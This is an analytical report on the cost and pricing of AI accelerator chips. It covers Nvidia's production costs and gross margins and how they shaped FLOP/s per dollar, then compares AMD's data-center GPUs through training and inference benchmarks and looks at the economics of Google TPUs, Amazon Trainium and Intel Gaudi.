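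Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each uncertain input from a plausible range. The news site gentic.news reports that the resulting total production cost was $5,700 to $7,300. At a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000, this implies a gross margin of 76% to 86% on the chip, or 79% to 84% using the central cost estimate of $6,400.

The estimate covers only the manufacture of the chip module. It excludes research, software and networking equipment.

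### Memory's growing share of the cost

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the share for logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%. Even if memory's cost were at the low end of its estimated range and every other component's cost were at the high end, memory would still have made up more than half of the total in late 2025.

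FLOP/s per dollar is therefore sensitive to the price of HBM, which does no arithmetic. If that price doubled, a B200 would cost about $10,000 to make. Nvidia could keep its price near $34,600, the midpoint of the range, and let its margin on the chip fall from 82% to 71%. Or it could keep the margin at 82% and charge about $54,000, which would cut FLOP/s per dollar by more than a third.

Nvidia's behavior in 2026 is closer to the second option. Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*, reports a warning from management that memory costs would put pressure on margins. Nvidia forecast a margin of 74% for the quarter to October and achieved almost 75%. According to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Nvidia has revised its pricing for fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027, because of rising costs. The server price increases of more than 15%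 are also due to begin then.

### The H100 and later chips

An H100 probably costs between $2,500 and $3,000 to make. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make. About $1,000 of that is for the H200's extra memory, so an H100 should cost about $2,500.

The H20 write-down provides an independent check. Nvidia reported that $1.9 billion of the $4.5 billion charge was for H20 inventory, which accounting rules value at production cost. Outside estimates put the number of unsold chips at 600,000 to 700,000, so each one cost $2,700 to $3,200. An H100 should cost a little less to make because it has slightly less memory.

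The H100 therefore had a gross margin of 89% to 93% at its launch price of $27,000 to $35,000. The margin was still at least 88% at $25,000, the average price of Hopper chips implied by Jensen Huang's sales figures.

Epoch AI's figures imply that a B300 costs roughly $7,700 to produce if 90% of packages work, or $8,500 if 80% do. The chip's 288 GB of memory would cost about $4,300 at the same price per GB, and Epoch AI assumes that its packaging costs 25% to 40% more than the B200's. At the GB300's estimated price, the margin would be about 78% to 84%, or slightly less after allowing for the Nvidia CPU included in that price.

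No similar breakdown seems to be public for Rubin. Its dies use a newer TSMC process, but Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs only about $2,500 more, which would add less than $200 to the cost of two large dies. The price of Rubin's newer type of memory affects its production cost much more.

### Why the company's margin is lower than the chip's

Nvidia's company-wide margin of 75% is well below the estimated margins on its data-center chips. This is partly because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger products, such as boards with eight GPUs and the trays that make up a rack. These products contain many parts that Nvidia buys from other companies, and Epoch AI thinks the products probably have lower margins than the chips.

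For example, suppose Nvidia sells a B200 for $35,000 together with $15,000 worth of other equipment. If the chip costs Nvidia $6,400 and the equipment $7,500, the margin is 82% on the chip but 72% on the whole sale. Nvidia's cost of revenue also includes expenses that a list of components leaves out, such as inventory charges and warranty repairs.

Gaming cards lower Nvidia's average gross margin a little further. Kyal reports a gross margin of 58.5% for gaming in the quarter to July 2026. If everything Nvidia sold outside its data-center business earned that margin, the data-center business earned about 76%. The company-wide margin is almost the same because the data-center business now brings in 93% of revenue.

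In fiscal 2022, data-center products brought in only about 40% of Nvidia's revenue. At the 2026 margins of 76% on data-center products and 58.5% on everything else, that mix would give an overall gross margin of 65.5%, close to the 65% Nvidia reported for fiscal 2022. The entire rise in gross margin since then could therefore have come from data-center products' growing share of revenue, without higher margins on either kind of product.

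The company-wide margin is therefore a limited guide to the margins on individual chips. It can rise while the margin on every Nvidia product stays the same, and it was near its peak in fiscal 2025 while Nvidia was replacing the H100 and H200 with the lower-margin B200.

### How much progress the margin absorbed

The next table compares the H100 and the B200. It uses the midpoints of their price ranges, in current dollars, and a production cost of $2,750 for the H100.

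| | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, TFLOP/s | 989 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| Production cost | $2,750 | $6,400 | 2.3 |
| Price | $30,700 | $34,600 | 1.1 |
| Gross margin on the chip | 91% | 82% | – |
| Share of the price that pays for production | 9% | 18% | 2.1 |
| GFLOP/s per dollar of production cost | 360 | 352 | 1.0 |
| GFLOP/s per dollar of price | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |

Production cost rose as much as speed did, so a dollar of manufacturing provided no more 16-bit arithmetic than before. Buyers got twice as much per dollar entirely because Nvidia's margin was smaller. A doubling usually takes two and a half years.

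The design of the B200 makes this result plausible. Nvidia got most of the extra speed by adding a second die rather than making each die faster, and it gave the chip 2.4 times as much memory. Both changes raise the production cost.

The result also holds reasonably well if the estimates are off. Across the cost ranges for both chips, the change in speed per dollar of production cost is between a 22% fall and a 20% rise. With the least favorable combination of prices, speed per dollar of price still rose by 54%. The number format matters more. If the B200 runs in FP4 and the H100 in FP8, speed per dollar of production cost roughly doubles.

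In the previous generation change, from the A100 to the H100, Nvidia's margin probably rose instead. The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100 and cost buyers about 2.5 times as much. If it cost 1.5 times as much to make, given its newer process and twice the memory of the original A100, speed per dollar of production cost doubled, but the higher margin reduced buyers' gain by a factor of 1.7, equivalent to 1.8 years of progress. At the A100's margin, the H100 would have sold for about $18,400, close to the $19,500 that The Next Platform had expected for the H100 module.

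On these assumptions, the margin on a single chip was 85% for the A100, 91% for the H100 and 82% for the B200. The technical improvement came mostly with the H100, but buyers received much of it only with the B200. This would help explain why 16-bit speed per dollar rose so little from the A100 to the H100 and so much from the H100 to the B200.

Since 2007, Nvidia's rising margins have reduced the gain in computing power per dollar by less than its company-wide figures suggest. Production costs fell from 54% of the company's revenue in fiscal 2008 to 25% in fiscal 2025, a factor of 2.2. But Nvidia's data-center cards already had higher margins than its other products in 2007, when the C870 sold for 2.5 times the price of its gaming counterpart. Even if extra memory raised the C870's production cost to $450, its margin was 70%, compared with 46% for the company. The increase from 70% to the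 B200's 82% reduced the gain in computing power per dollar by a factor of only 1.6.

If Nvidia's gross margin had stayed constant, speed per dollar would have risen roughly 700- to 900-fold from the C870 to the B200, rather than 425-fold, and would have doubled every 1.8 to 1.9 years rather than every 2.0.

### Scarcity, market power and research

There are several explanations for Nvidia's high margin, and they imply different things about what would happen to FLOP/s per dollar if competition grew.

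One explanation for Nvidia's high gross margin is that chips are scarce. When Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand, it can charge what the most eager buyers will pay. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% to 99% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity for AI chips around the end of 2024 and 97% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2025, but only about 10% of TSMC's capacity for advanced logic dies in 2025.

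According to IFP, a US think tank, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s if the supply of HBM is fixed, because both chips use the same memory stacks. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast, so the delayed chips would have 1.7 times as much computing power as the H200s made instead.

Each gigabyte of HBM costs Nvidia about $15 and supports about $180 of B200 sales, so memory makers could charge much more, and they have begun to do so. Scarcity alone therefore does not explain why Nvidia keeps the profit. While memory is scarce, more competition among chip designers would not help buyers much, because the new rivals would need the same memory and would bid up its price. FLOP/s per dollar would improve only when memory makers expanded production.

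The second explanation is market power. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, and moving software written for CUDA to other chips takes work. Morningstar, an investment research firm, attributed Nvidia's 75% adjusted gross margin in the quarter ending October 2023 to its pricing power. Three years later, quarterly revenue had grown from $18.1 billion to $115.8 billion, and the adjusted margin was still 75%. A temporary shortage would normally ease as output grows this much, though demand also grew quickly.

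The packaging shortage offers a test of the two explanations. Nvidia (2025) reported gross margins of 74.6% for the quarter to October 2024, when packaging was scarce, and 73.4% a year later, when the four designers were using about 85% of capacity. The small fall favors the market power explanation, but the test is weak because HBM became scarcer over the same year.

If market power explains Nvidia's gross margin, competition would substantially increase the FLOP/s buyers get per dollar. A fall in the margin from 75% to 60% would raise FLOP/s per dollar by 60%, equivalent to 1.7 years of progress, and a fall to 50% would double it. This gain would happen only once, and after prices had adjusted, FLOP/s per dollar could grow no faster than F/C.

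The third explanation is that the margin pays for research and software. Gross margin excludes the cost of designing chips, and Nvidia employs thousands of engineers to develop chips and the software that runs on them. But research and development cost $7.1 billion in the quarter to July 2026, only about 10% of gross profit, down from 13% a year earlier. Counting this spending as a product cost would lower the margin from 75% to 68%. Investors may also expect a return for the years when CUDA earned little, but that is hard to measure.

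To the extent that the margin pays for research, competition could slow later progress by leaving less money for new designs. But at the July quarter's sales volumes, Nvidia could have cut all its prices by about two-thirds and still covered production and operating expenses, including research. That would have tripled FLOP/s per dollar, the equivalent of about four years of progress.

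## AMD's data-center GPUs as a check on the Nvidia record

At July 2026 prices, AMD's MI355X provides 29% more peak speed than Nvidia's B200 per dollar spent on owning and running the chip, but this advantage often disappears in use. In recent tests on three language models, the MI355X processed from 75% less to 20% more text per dollar than the B200.

AMD is a useful check on the Nvidia record because TSMC makes both companies' data-center processors, and both companies place high-bandwidth memory beside them. If AMD's FLOP/s per dollar grew as fast as Nvidia's, the growth would probably come from technology available to both. If AMD charged much less for the same peak speed, part of Nvidia's price would reflect better software or a higher margin. Peak speeds and prices cannot separate those two explanations, so the comparison also needs tests of how fast the chips run real workloads.

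### Peak speed per dollar

Purchase prices for AMD's Instinct data-center GPUs are hard to establish, so the table uses July 2026 estimates of hourly cost from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. The estimates are for a very large cloud company that owns its chips. They spread the purchase price over several years and include the server, network, electricity and space. The last column shows how many 16-bit operations a dollar would buy if the chip always ran at its peak dense speed.

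| Chip | 16-bit, TFLOP/s | FP8, TFLOP/s | FP4, TFLOP/s | Memory | Cost per hour | 16-bit FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | About 2,600 | – | 192 GB | $0.95 | 5.0 × 10^18 |
| AMD MI325X | About 1,300 | 2,615 | – | 256 GB | $1.10 | 4.3 × 10^18 |
| AMD MI355X | 2,516 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 288 GB | $1.50 | 6.0 × 10^18 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 GB | $1.17 | 3.0 × 10^18 |
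| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 192 GB | $1.73 | 4.7 × 10^18 |

The MI355X figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X*, and the MI325X figures come from SemiAnalysis' *MI355X vs MI325X*. The 16-bit speed used for the MI325X is half its FP8 speed. The MI325X offers less arithmetic per dollar than the MI300X because it adds memory but no speed, much like Nvidia's H200.

On paper, the MI300X provides 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as the H100, and the MI355X provides 1.3 times as much as the B200. The MI355X has the same advantage in FP8 and FP4.

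These ratios probably understate the difference in chip prices, because the hourly costs include other equipment and services. Over four years, the 23-cent hourly gap between the MI355X and the B200 adds up to about $8,000. If all of that came from the chip's price, the MI355X would sell for roughly $26,500, compared with about $34,600 for the B200. But some of the saving probably comes from cheaper networks. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, found that networking accounted for nearly 40% of the saving from building a large cluster with MI300X chips instead of H200s. The same share here would put the MI355X at about $30,000. At these prices, the MI355X would offer 1.3 to 1.5 times as much peak speed per dollar as the B200. Both MI355X estimates are weak because they ignore differences in power use and financing.

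#### Growth from one generation to the next

AMD's speeds have grown about as fast as Nvidia's. The MI355X, which began shipping around the second half of 2025, has 1.9 times the 16-bit speed of the MI300X, which launched in late 2023. That is a doubling time of a little under two years, compared with 1.8 years for Nvidia from the H100 to the B200. The similar rates support the view that growth in speed reflects shared technology.

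There is too little evidence on speed per dollar to estimate a growth rate. At July 2026 costs, AMD's MI355X offers 22% more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar than the MI300X, while Nvidia's B200 offers 54% more than the H100. Comparing both generations at the same date's costs can understate growth, and Nvidia's gain at launch prices was about twofold. Still, AMD's advantage over Nvidia in arithmetic per dollar shrank between the two generations, possibly because AMD could charge more per FLOP as its software improved.

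According to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), AMD's next chip, the MI455X, has a peak FP8 speed of 20,000 TFLOP/s and 432 GB of memory. Nvidia's Rubin has 17,500 TFLOP/s and 288 GB. From the MI300X to the MI455X, AMD's peak FP8 speed would double every 1.0 to 1.2 years, depending on whether the MI455X counts as a 2026 or a 2027 product. Nvidia's doubled about every 1.2 years from the H100 to Rubin. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis expected low-volume production of AMD's new system in the second half of the year and large-scale use to begin by the second quarter of 2027. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that production of complete racks was still increasing slowly.

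### The 2024 training test

Patel and colleagues spent five months testing the MI300X against Nvidia's H100 and H200. They began with matrix multiplications of the sizes Meta had used to train its Llama 70B language model. The MI300X ran a special software package that a senior AMD engineer had assembled, while the Nvidia chips ran publicly available software.

The next table compares the MI300X with the H100. The last column gives the speeds divided by the hourly costs above. Those costs are from 2026, so the column indicates how the chips compare rather than what buyers paid in 2024.

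| Measure | H100, TFLOP/s | MI300X, TFLOP/s | MI300X speed relative to H100 | MI300X speed per dollar relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, peak | 989 | 1,307 | 1.32 | 1.63 |
| 16-bit, measured | 720 | 620 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| FP8, peak | 1,979 | About 2,600 | 1.32 | 1.63 |
| FP8, measured | 1,280 | 990 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The H100 reached 73% of its 16-bit peak, while the MI300X reached only 47%. This gap removed almost all of AMD's advantage per dollar, even though the task was little more than multiplying and adding.

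The gap was wider when training whole models. The test used a GPT model with 1.5 billion weights, Llama 3 8B, four layers of Llama 3 70B, and Mistral 7B. With the stable public version of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, the MI300X was slower than both Nvidia chips on every model in 16-bit training, by a factor of more than 2.5 in the worst cases. Patel and colleagues concluded that the MI300X cost less to own but delivered less training per dollar on public software.

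AMD asked for a delay in publication so that the tests could include an unfinished development version of its software. With that version, the MI300X beat the H100 and H200 on both Llama models but still trailed on the small GPT model. This is good evidence that software, rather than the chip, had caused much of the shortfall. But most users install stable releases, and the development version took about five hours to build.

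The test measured how quickly the chips processed training data, not how quickly a model reached a given quality. MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, measures the time to reach a given quality. Nvidia had submitted MLPerf training results for more than 11,000 H100s, but AMD had submitted none by December 2024, so MLPerf could not settle the comparison. MLPerf training results are also times rather than costs, and companies often tune their entries in ways that ordinary users would not, so a comparison per dollar would need separate prices and some allowance for tuning.

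### Why the MI300X fell short

Much of the problem was in the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. AMD had two libraries of kernels for matrix multiplication, and for part of 2024 one common PyTorch command used the slower one, while another command for the same calculation used the faster one. AMD's software also often chose a poor method for a given matrix size, so users had to run a tuning process that took an hour or two and repeat it after small changes to their code.

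Errors elsewhere reduced performance more. For a couple of months, AMD's kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another, ran at less than 20 TFLOP/s, under 2% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Patel and colleagues blamed insufficient testing and said nobody at AMD had noticed the problem until outsiders reported it.

The links between GPUs were a hardware limit on the MI300X. Both companies' servers hold eight GPUs, and each GPU is rated to exchange data with the others at a total of about 450 GB per second. Nvidia routes the data through switches, so one H100 can use the full speed to reach any other. The MI300X divides its total among seven direct links of 64 GB per second each, so two MI300Xs working as a pair can use only a seventh of the rated speed.

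Communication between servers added to the difference. The H100 was 10% to 25% faster than the MI300X when training on two servers. In a test with 32 GPUs, the MI300X took about twice as long as the H100 to combine results from all the chips, which training does constantly. AMD's communication software team had regular access to fewer than 32 MI300Xs, while Nvidia's could use a cluster of 11,000 H100s.

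### Tests of running models

SemiAnalysis has since concentrated on running models rather than training them. It began with *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which found that the better chip depended on the task. In October 2025, *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced a benchmark that reruns its tests every night because software changes so quickly.

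The benchmark reports cost per million tokens at a given reply speed, measured in tokens per second for each user. Serving many users at once makes better use of a chip but slows each user's reply, so faster replies cost more per token. Which of two chips is the better value can depend on the reply speed.

The first results were mixed. In a text-summarization test with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the MI355X was cheaper per token than the B200 at reply speeds below 225 tokens per second. The B200 was clearly faster on Llama 70B in FP4. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the results showed that the company's chips were competitive on total cost.

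By February 2026, AMD had caught up in some configurations. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that the MI355X roughly matched the B200 in FP8 when both used SGLang, an open-source program for running models. The MI355X fell behind when operators combined FP4 with two methods that large AI companies use. One assigns reading the prompt and writing the reply to separate groups of chips, and the other spreads a model's specialized parts across many chips. AMD's software handled these methods reasonably well separately but poorly together. Nvidia's serving program was also faster than SGLang.

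The next table shows later comparisons of the MI355X with the B200, from SemiAnalysis's continuously updated pages for DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3. All use the July 2026 hourly costs. The last column divides the MI355X's tokens per dollar by the B200's, so a number below 1 means the B200 gives more tokens per dollar.

| Model and format | Tokens per second per user | B200, cost per million tokens | MI355X, cost per million tokens | MI355X tokens per dollar relative to B200 |
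|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, FP4 | 87 | $0.060 | $0.053 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek R1, FP4 | 158 | $0.23 | $0.19 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek R1, FP4 | 230 | $0.38 | $0.53 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, FP4 | 37 | $0.160 | $0.310 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, FP4 | 67 | $0.327 | $1.337 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, FP4 | 98 | $2.039 | $2.104 | 0.97 |
| GLM 5.3, FP8 | 98 | $0.056 | $0.057 | 0.98 |
| GLM 5.3, FP8 | 151 | $0.073 | $0.085 | 0.86 |
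| GLM 5.3, FP8 | 203 | $0.11 | $0.099 | 1.15 |

Peak speeds and hourly costs imply a ratio of 1.29 in every row, but the MI355X never reaches it. It comes closest on DeepSeek R1, an older model that AMD's engineers have had longer to work on. Costs are comparable only within a row because the tests use different prompts. The DeepSeek R1 test has about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the V4 Pro test has 1,000 of each, and the GLM test replays real sessions of an AI agent writing software.

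A test that AMD helped organize was more favorable. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200 Inference Evaluation* (2026) reported that the MI355X was typically about 30% faster than the B200 on GPT-OSS 120B and 27% faster on Qwen3-Next-80B, but 14% slower on Kimi K2.6. In the best case, the MI355X produced 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, with costs based on rental rates rather than ownership. AMD's involvement is a reason for caution about the choice of models and settings, although the test included one model on which its GPU was slower.

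#### How quickly the ranking changes

Software updates can reverse these comparisons within weeks. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested chips on recorded coding sessions in which half of the requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro were longer than about 88,000 tokens. Before August 21, 2026, the MI355X matched the B200 on performance per dollar, measured by the time to complete a request, with each chip running a different open-source program. Improvements to vLLM, the B200's program, then put Nvidia ahead.

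The change was even larger for GLM. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists a cost of $0.029 per million tokens on the B200 and $0.028 on the MI355X for GLM 5.2 and 5.3 in FP4. The B200's cost had fallen by 53% since October 2, while the MI355X's had risen by 7% since October 6. The MI355X therefore provided about 2.4 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200 in early October, but the chips were almost level within two months, although neither chip's peak speed had changed.

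The comparison also depends on which program runs the model. In August, AMD's chips cost up to five times as much per token as Nvidia's on GLM 5.3 when both used SGLang and gave each user 150 tokens per second. Quilici and colleagues argued that Nvidia would have been cheaper even if AMD had given its hardware away, because operators would still have had to pay for power and space. This looks slightly too strong, since Chen and colleagues put those costs at less than 20% of the total, so free hardware would have made AMD at least roughly equal. With AMD's own program, ATOM, the MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 systems on GLM 5.3 at some settings, but ATOM lacks features that operators need, and few companies use it.

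Delivered speed can also improve much more than peak speed. The MI355X has 1.9 times the FP8 peak of the MI325X, but in the February 2026 tests it ran DeepSeek R1 almost four times as fast at one setting and cost nearly two-thirds less per token. Quilici and colleagues found a similar pattern in Nvidia's chips, with the B300 in FP4 providing 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 on Qwen3.5. The B300's peak speed per dollar of ownership is only about 3.5 times as high, even with each chip in its fastest format. The newer chips' larger memory explains part of the difference. Another reason is that engineers spend less time adapting new models to old chips, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* points out.

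#### AMD's response

Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) reported in *AMD 2.0* in April 2025 that AMD had begun working on its software with much more urgency soon after the 2024 training test. Between December 2025 and January 2026, software updates nearly doubled the MI355X's output on DeepSeek R1 in FP4 at the same reply speed. AMD also began adding its improvements to the standard versions of open-source programs instead of maintaining separate copies.

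SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. By July 2026, Shan and colleagues thought AMD had a great chance if it solved its production problems and gave its programmers enough GPUs for testing. They also reported that Anthropic planned to deploy two gigawatts of AMD chips. AMD has fewer software engineers than Nvidia, and AI agents may help by doing some of the programming, although each agent also needs GPUs to test its code.

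### Margins and rebates

AMD probably earns a lower margin than Nvidia on each chip, but public evidence does not show how much lower. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some GPU sellers had gross margins of up to 75% and others had margins below 50%. They did not name the companies, but their benchmark covered only Nvidia and AMD, and 75% is Nvidia's margin.

AMD's chips offer 1.3 to 1.5 times as much peak speed per dollar as Nvidia's. This is less than the twofold gain expected from a margin of 50% instead of 75%, which would halve the price at the same production cost. One possible reason is that AMD needs more hardware for the same speed. According to Shan and colleagues, the MI455X contains more processor silicon than any other chip on the market. It also has 50% more memory than Rubin, but its FP8 speed is only 14% higher.

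Higher production costs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. At a price of $26,500 to $30,000 and a 50% margin, an MI355X would cost $13,000 to $15,000 to make, at least twice as much as a B200. Its extra memory would account for only about $1,400 of the difference. Either AMD charges less than the hourly costs imply, or its margin on this chip is well above 50%.

AMD's company-wide gross margin is an even weaker guide to the margin on a single chip than Nvidia's, because AMD also sells processors for personal computers and servers. For example, if a chipmaker has an overall margin of 50% and gets a fifth of its revenue from AI chips, the margin on those chips is 50% if its other products also earn 50%, but only 30% if they earn 55%. An error in the estimated margin on the other products therefore produces an error four times as large in the margin on AI chips.

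Some of AMD's largest customers also receive part of the price back in AMD stock. Shan and colleagues estimate that these rebates could reach about 105% of what OpenAI and Meta pay for AMD's systems, if the two companies buy enough computing power and AMD's share price reaches $600. The net price would be negative, and FLOP/s per dollar would have no meaning for those buyers. They will receive less if the share price stays lower, so nobody can yet calculate their net cost. Other customers pay in full, so the hourly cost estimates are a better guide for them.

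## Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei accelerators

Google gets about three times as much 16-bit speed per dollar from its newest TPU as buyers get from Nvidia's B200. Most of that advantage comes from Google paying less in seller's margin, and outside buyers of the same TPU get much less of the advantage.

### Chips without a purchase price

Most trend estimates leave these chips out because they often lack a purchase price. Google designed its TPUs, and Amazon its Trainium chips, mainly for their own data centers, and until recently both companies rented the chips to customers but did not sell them. Our World in Data excludes TPUs from its price-performance series. Epoch AI's sales-based series includes most of the recent TPUs and Trainium2. It omits Amazon's earlier chips because Epoch AI had no price for them, and its sales data does not cover Intel's Gaudi.

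Rental prices are a poor substitute for purchase prices because they include electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit, and because the chip's owner sets them. Epoch AI instead uses the prices that manufacturing partners charge. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at Nvidia's price in late 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times.

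### Google's TPUs

Lynskey's *Google TPUs Series* lists the speeds of the older TPUs in the table, and Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists those of the last three. The costs and prices are Epoch AI's estimates, in current dollars. A dash means no estimate is available.

| TPU | Year | 16-bit, TFLOP/s | Memory, GB | Production cost | Price to Google | 16-bit, GFLOP/s per dollar of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
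| v2 | 2017 | 45 | 16 | – | – | – |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 | – | – | – |
| v4 | 2020 | 275 | 32 | $1,100–1,500 | $3,400 | 81 |
| v5e | 2023 | 197 | 16 | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 73 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 95 | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 77 |
| v6e | 2024 | 918 | 32 | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 224 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 2,307 | 192 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 192 |

Google pays a seller's margin to Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished layouts, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%. Other analysts' estimates of the TPU v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000.

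Speed per dollar hardly changed from the v4 to the v5p, then almost tripled with the v6e. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) explains that Google had limited peak speed partly for reliability and partly because its main AI workload was recommendation models, which do little arithmetic per byte they read. Language models need far more. Google made each matrix unit four times as large in the v6e, which has twice the v5p's peak speed on a similar area of silicon.

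The v6e was also cheap because it had little memory. The v7 has six times as much, so its 16-bit speed per dollar is 14% lower than the v6e's. Its FP8 speed per dollar is 1.7 times the v6e's, because the v7 runs FP8 twice as fast as 16-bit, while the v6e runs both at the same speed.

#### What outside buyers pay

In October 2025, Google and the AI developer Anthropic confirmed a deal for up to a million TPUs. According to Patel and colleagues, Broadcom would sell Anthropic 400,000 TPU v7s in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. That is 92 GFLOP/s per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic. Estimates that Epoch AI collected put racks of Nvidia's GB200 at $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, or 51 to 69 GFLOP/s per dollar. By these figures, Anthropic would get 1.3 to 1.8 times as much computing power per dollar as a buyer of GB200 racks.

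Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 chips from Google under contracts that Patel and colleagues value at $42 billion, or $70,000 per chip. The rent also covers electricity, buildings and operation over several years. If the contracts last five years, it comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour.

Patel and colleagues also estimate that a v7 costs Google about 44% less to own and run than a GB200, and that customers who rent from Google save up to 30%. The v7's peak speed is 8% lower than the GB200's, so it would give Google about 1.6 times as much peak computing per dollar, and customers up to 1.3 times as much. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) attributes the 44% figure to Google, but it comes from SemiAnalysis' cost model.

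Tests on a real model support the smaller advantage for outside buyers. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, ran Qwen3.5, an open language model with 397 billion weights, in FP8. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the v7, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300, so the v7 produced 23% more tokens per dollar than the B200. At 20 tokens per second per user, it produced 50% more at an outside owner's costs and 77% more at Google's cost of $1.03 an hour.

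The 50% and 77% figures imply that an outside owner pays about $1.21 an hour. At that cost, and at the $1.73 an hour given earlier for the B200, the v7 offers 47% more peak FP8 speed per dollar. TPUs therefore achieved much of their theoretical advantage in practice, which AMD's MI355X often failed to do. But this result came from one model, which Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning for, on software still in private testing. The v7 also took longer to begin its replies at the slower setting, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for the B200. Nvidia's chips kept the lead for users who could accept FP4, which the v7 does not support.

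Direct sales should make TPU prices easier to establish. SemiAnalysis expects more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from July 2026 to the end of 2027 to go directly to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

### Amazon's Trainium

Trainium2 has a peak speed of 650 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about two-thirds of the H100's. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip costs Amazon about $4,000, which gives 160 GFLOP/s per dollar. This is roughly four times what an H100 buyer got in 2025, but it doesn't mean that Amazon's technology is cheaper, because an H100 costs Nvidia only about $2,750 to make and at that cost provides more than twice as much speed per dollar as Trainium2.

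According to UncoverAlpha, an investor newsletter, Amazon advertised 30% to 40% better price-performance for customers renting Trainium2 than for those renting its GPU servers of the same period. Amazon sets both rents, so the claim partly reflects its pricing policy. The advertised advantage for customers is also much smaller than the fourfold advantage on Amazon's own purchases, which suggests that Amazon keeps much of the saving, although rents cover many costs besides the chip.

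Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) claims the best price-performance for the largest models, but includes no figure or named rival to support this. It lists a peak of 362,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 for a 144-chip system, or about 2,500 per chip. Amazon says this system is up to 4.4 times as fast as its predecessor, which implies about 82,000 TFLOP/s for the older one. Based on Trainium2's speed per chip, the older system had only about 63 chips, so more than half of the improvement came from adding chips. Speed per chip rose about 1.9-fold.

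Amazon reports a larger gain, threefold per chip, in running OpenAI's GPT-OSS model. Trainium3 would offer more peak FP8 speed per dollar than Trainium2 only if it cost Amazon less than about $7,700.

### Intel's Gaudi

Intel published prices for its Gaudi accelerators in June 2024, an unusual step. CRN's *Intel Reveals 8-Chip Gaudi 3 Platform Price, Upending Industry Norm Of Secrecy* (2024) gives a list price to server makers such as Dell of $125,000 for a board with eight Gaudi 3 chips, or $15,625 per chip. A board with eight of the older Gaudi 2 chips cost $65,000, or $8,125 per chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Gaudi 3 will cost half the price of Nvidia's H100* (2024).

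Data Center Dynamics (2024) lists Gaudi 3 at 1,835 TFLOP/s in FP8, or 117 GFLOP/s per dollar at Intel's price. An H100 cost about $25,000 to $32,000 that year, or 62 to 79 GFLOP/s per dollar. Gaudi 3 therefore offered 1.5 to 1.9 times as much computing power per dollar. Its advantage was actually larger, because Intel's price includes the board and, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Gaudi 2 8x OAM UBB $65K Gaudi 3 $125K* (2024), networking.

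The lead in 16-bit arithmetic was probably three- to fourfold. *Intel details Gaudi 3 at Vision 2024* (Tom's Hardware, 2024) reports Intel's claim that Gaudi 3 was twice as fast as Gaudi 2 in FP8 and four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. If Gaudi 2, like most chips, ran 16-bit arithmetic at half its FP8 speed, then Gaudi 3 ran both formats equally fast.

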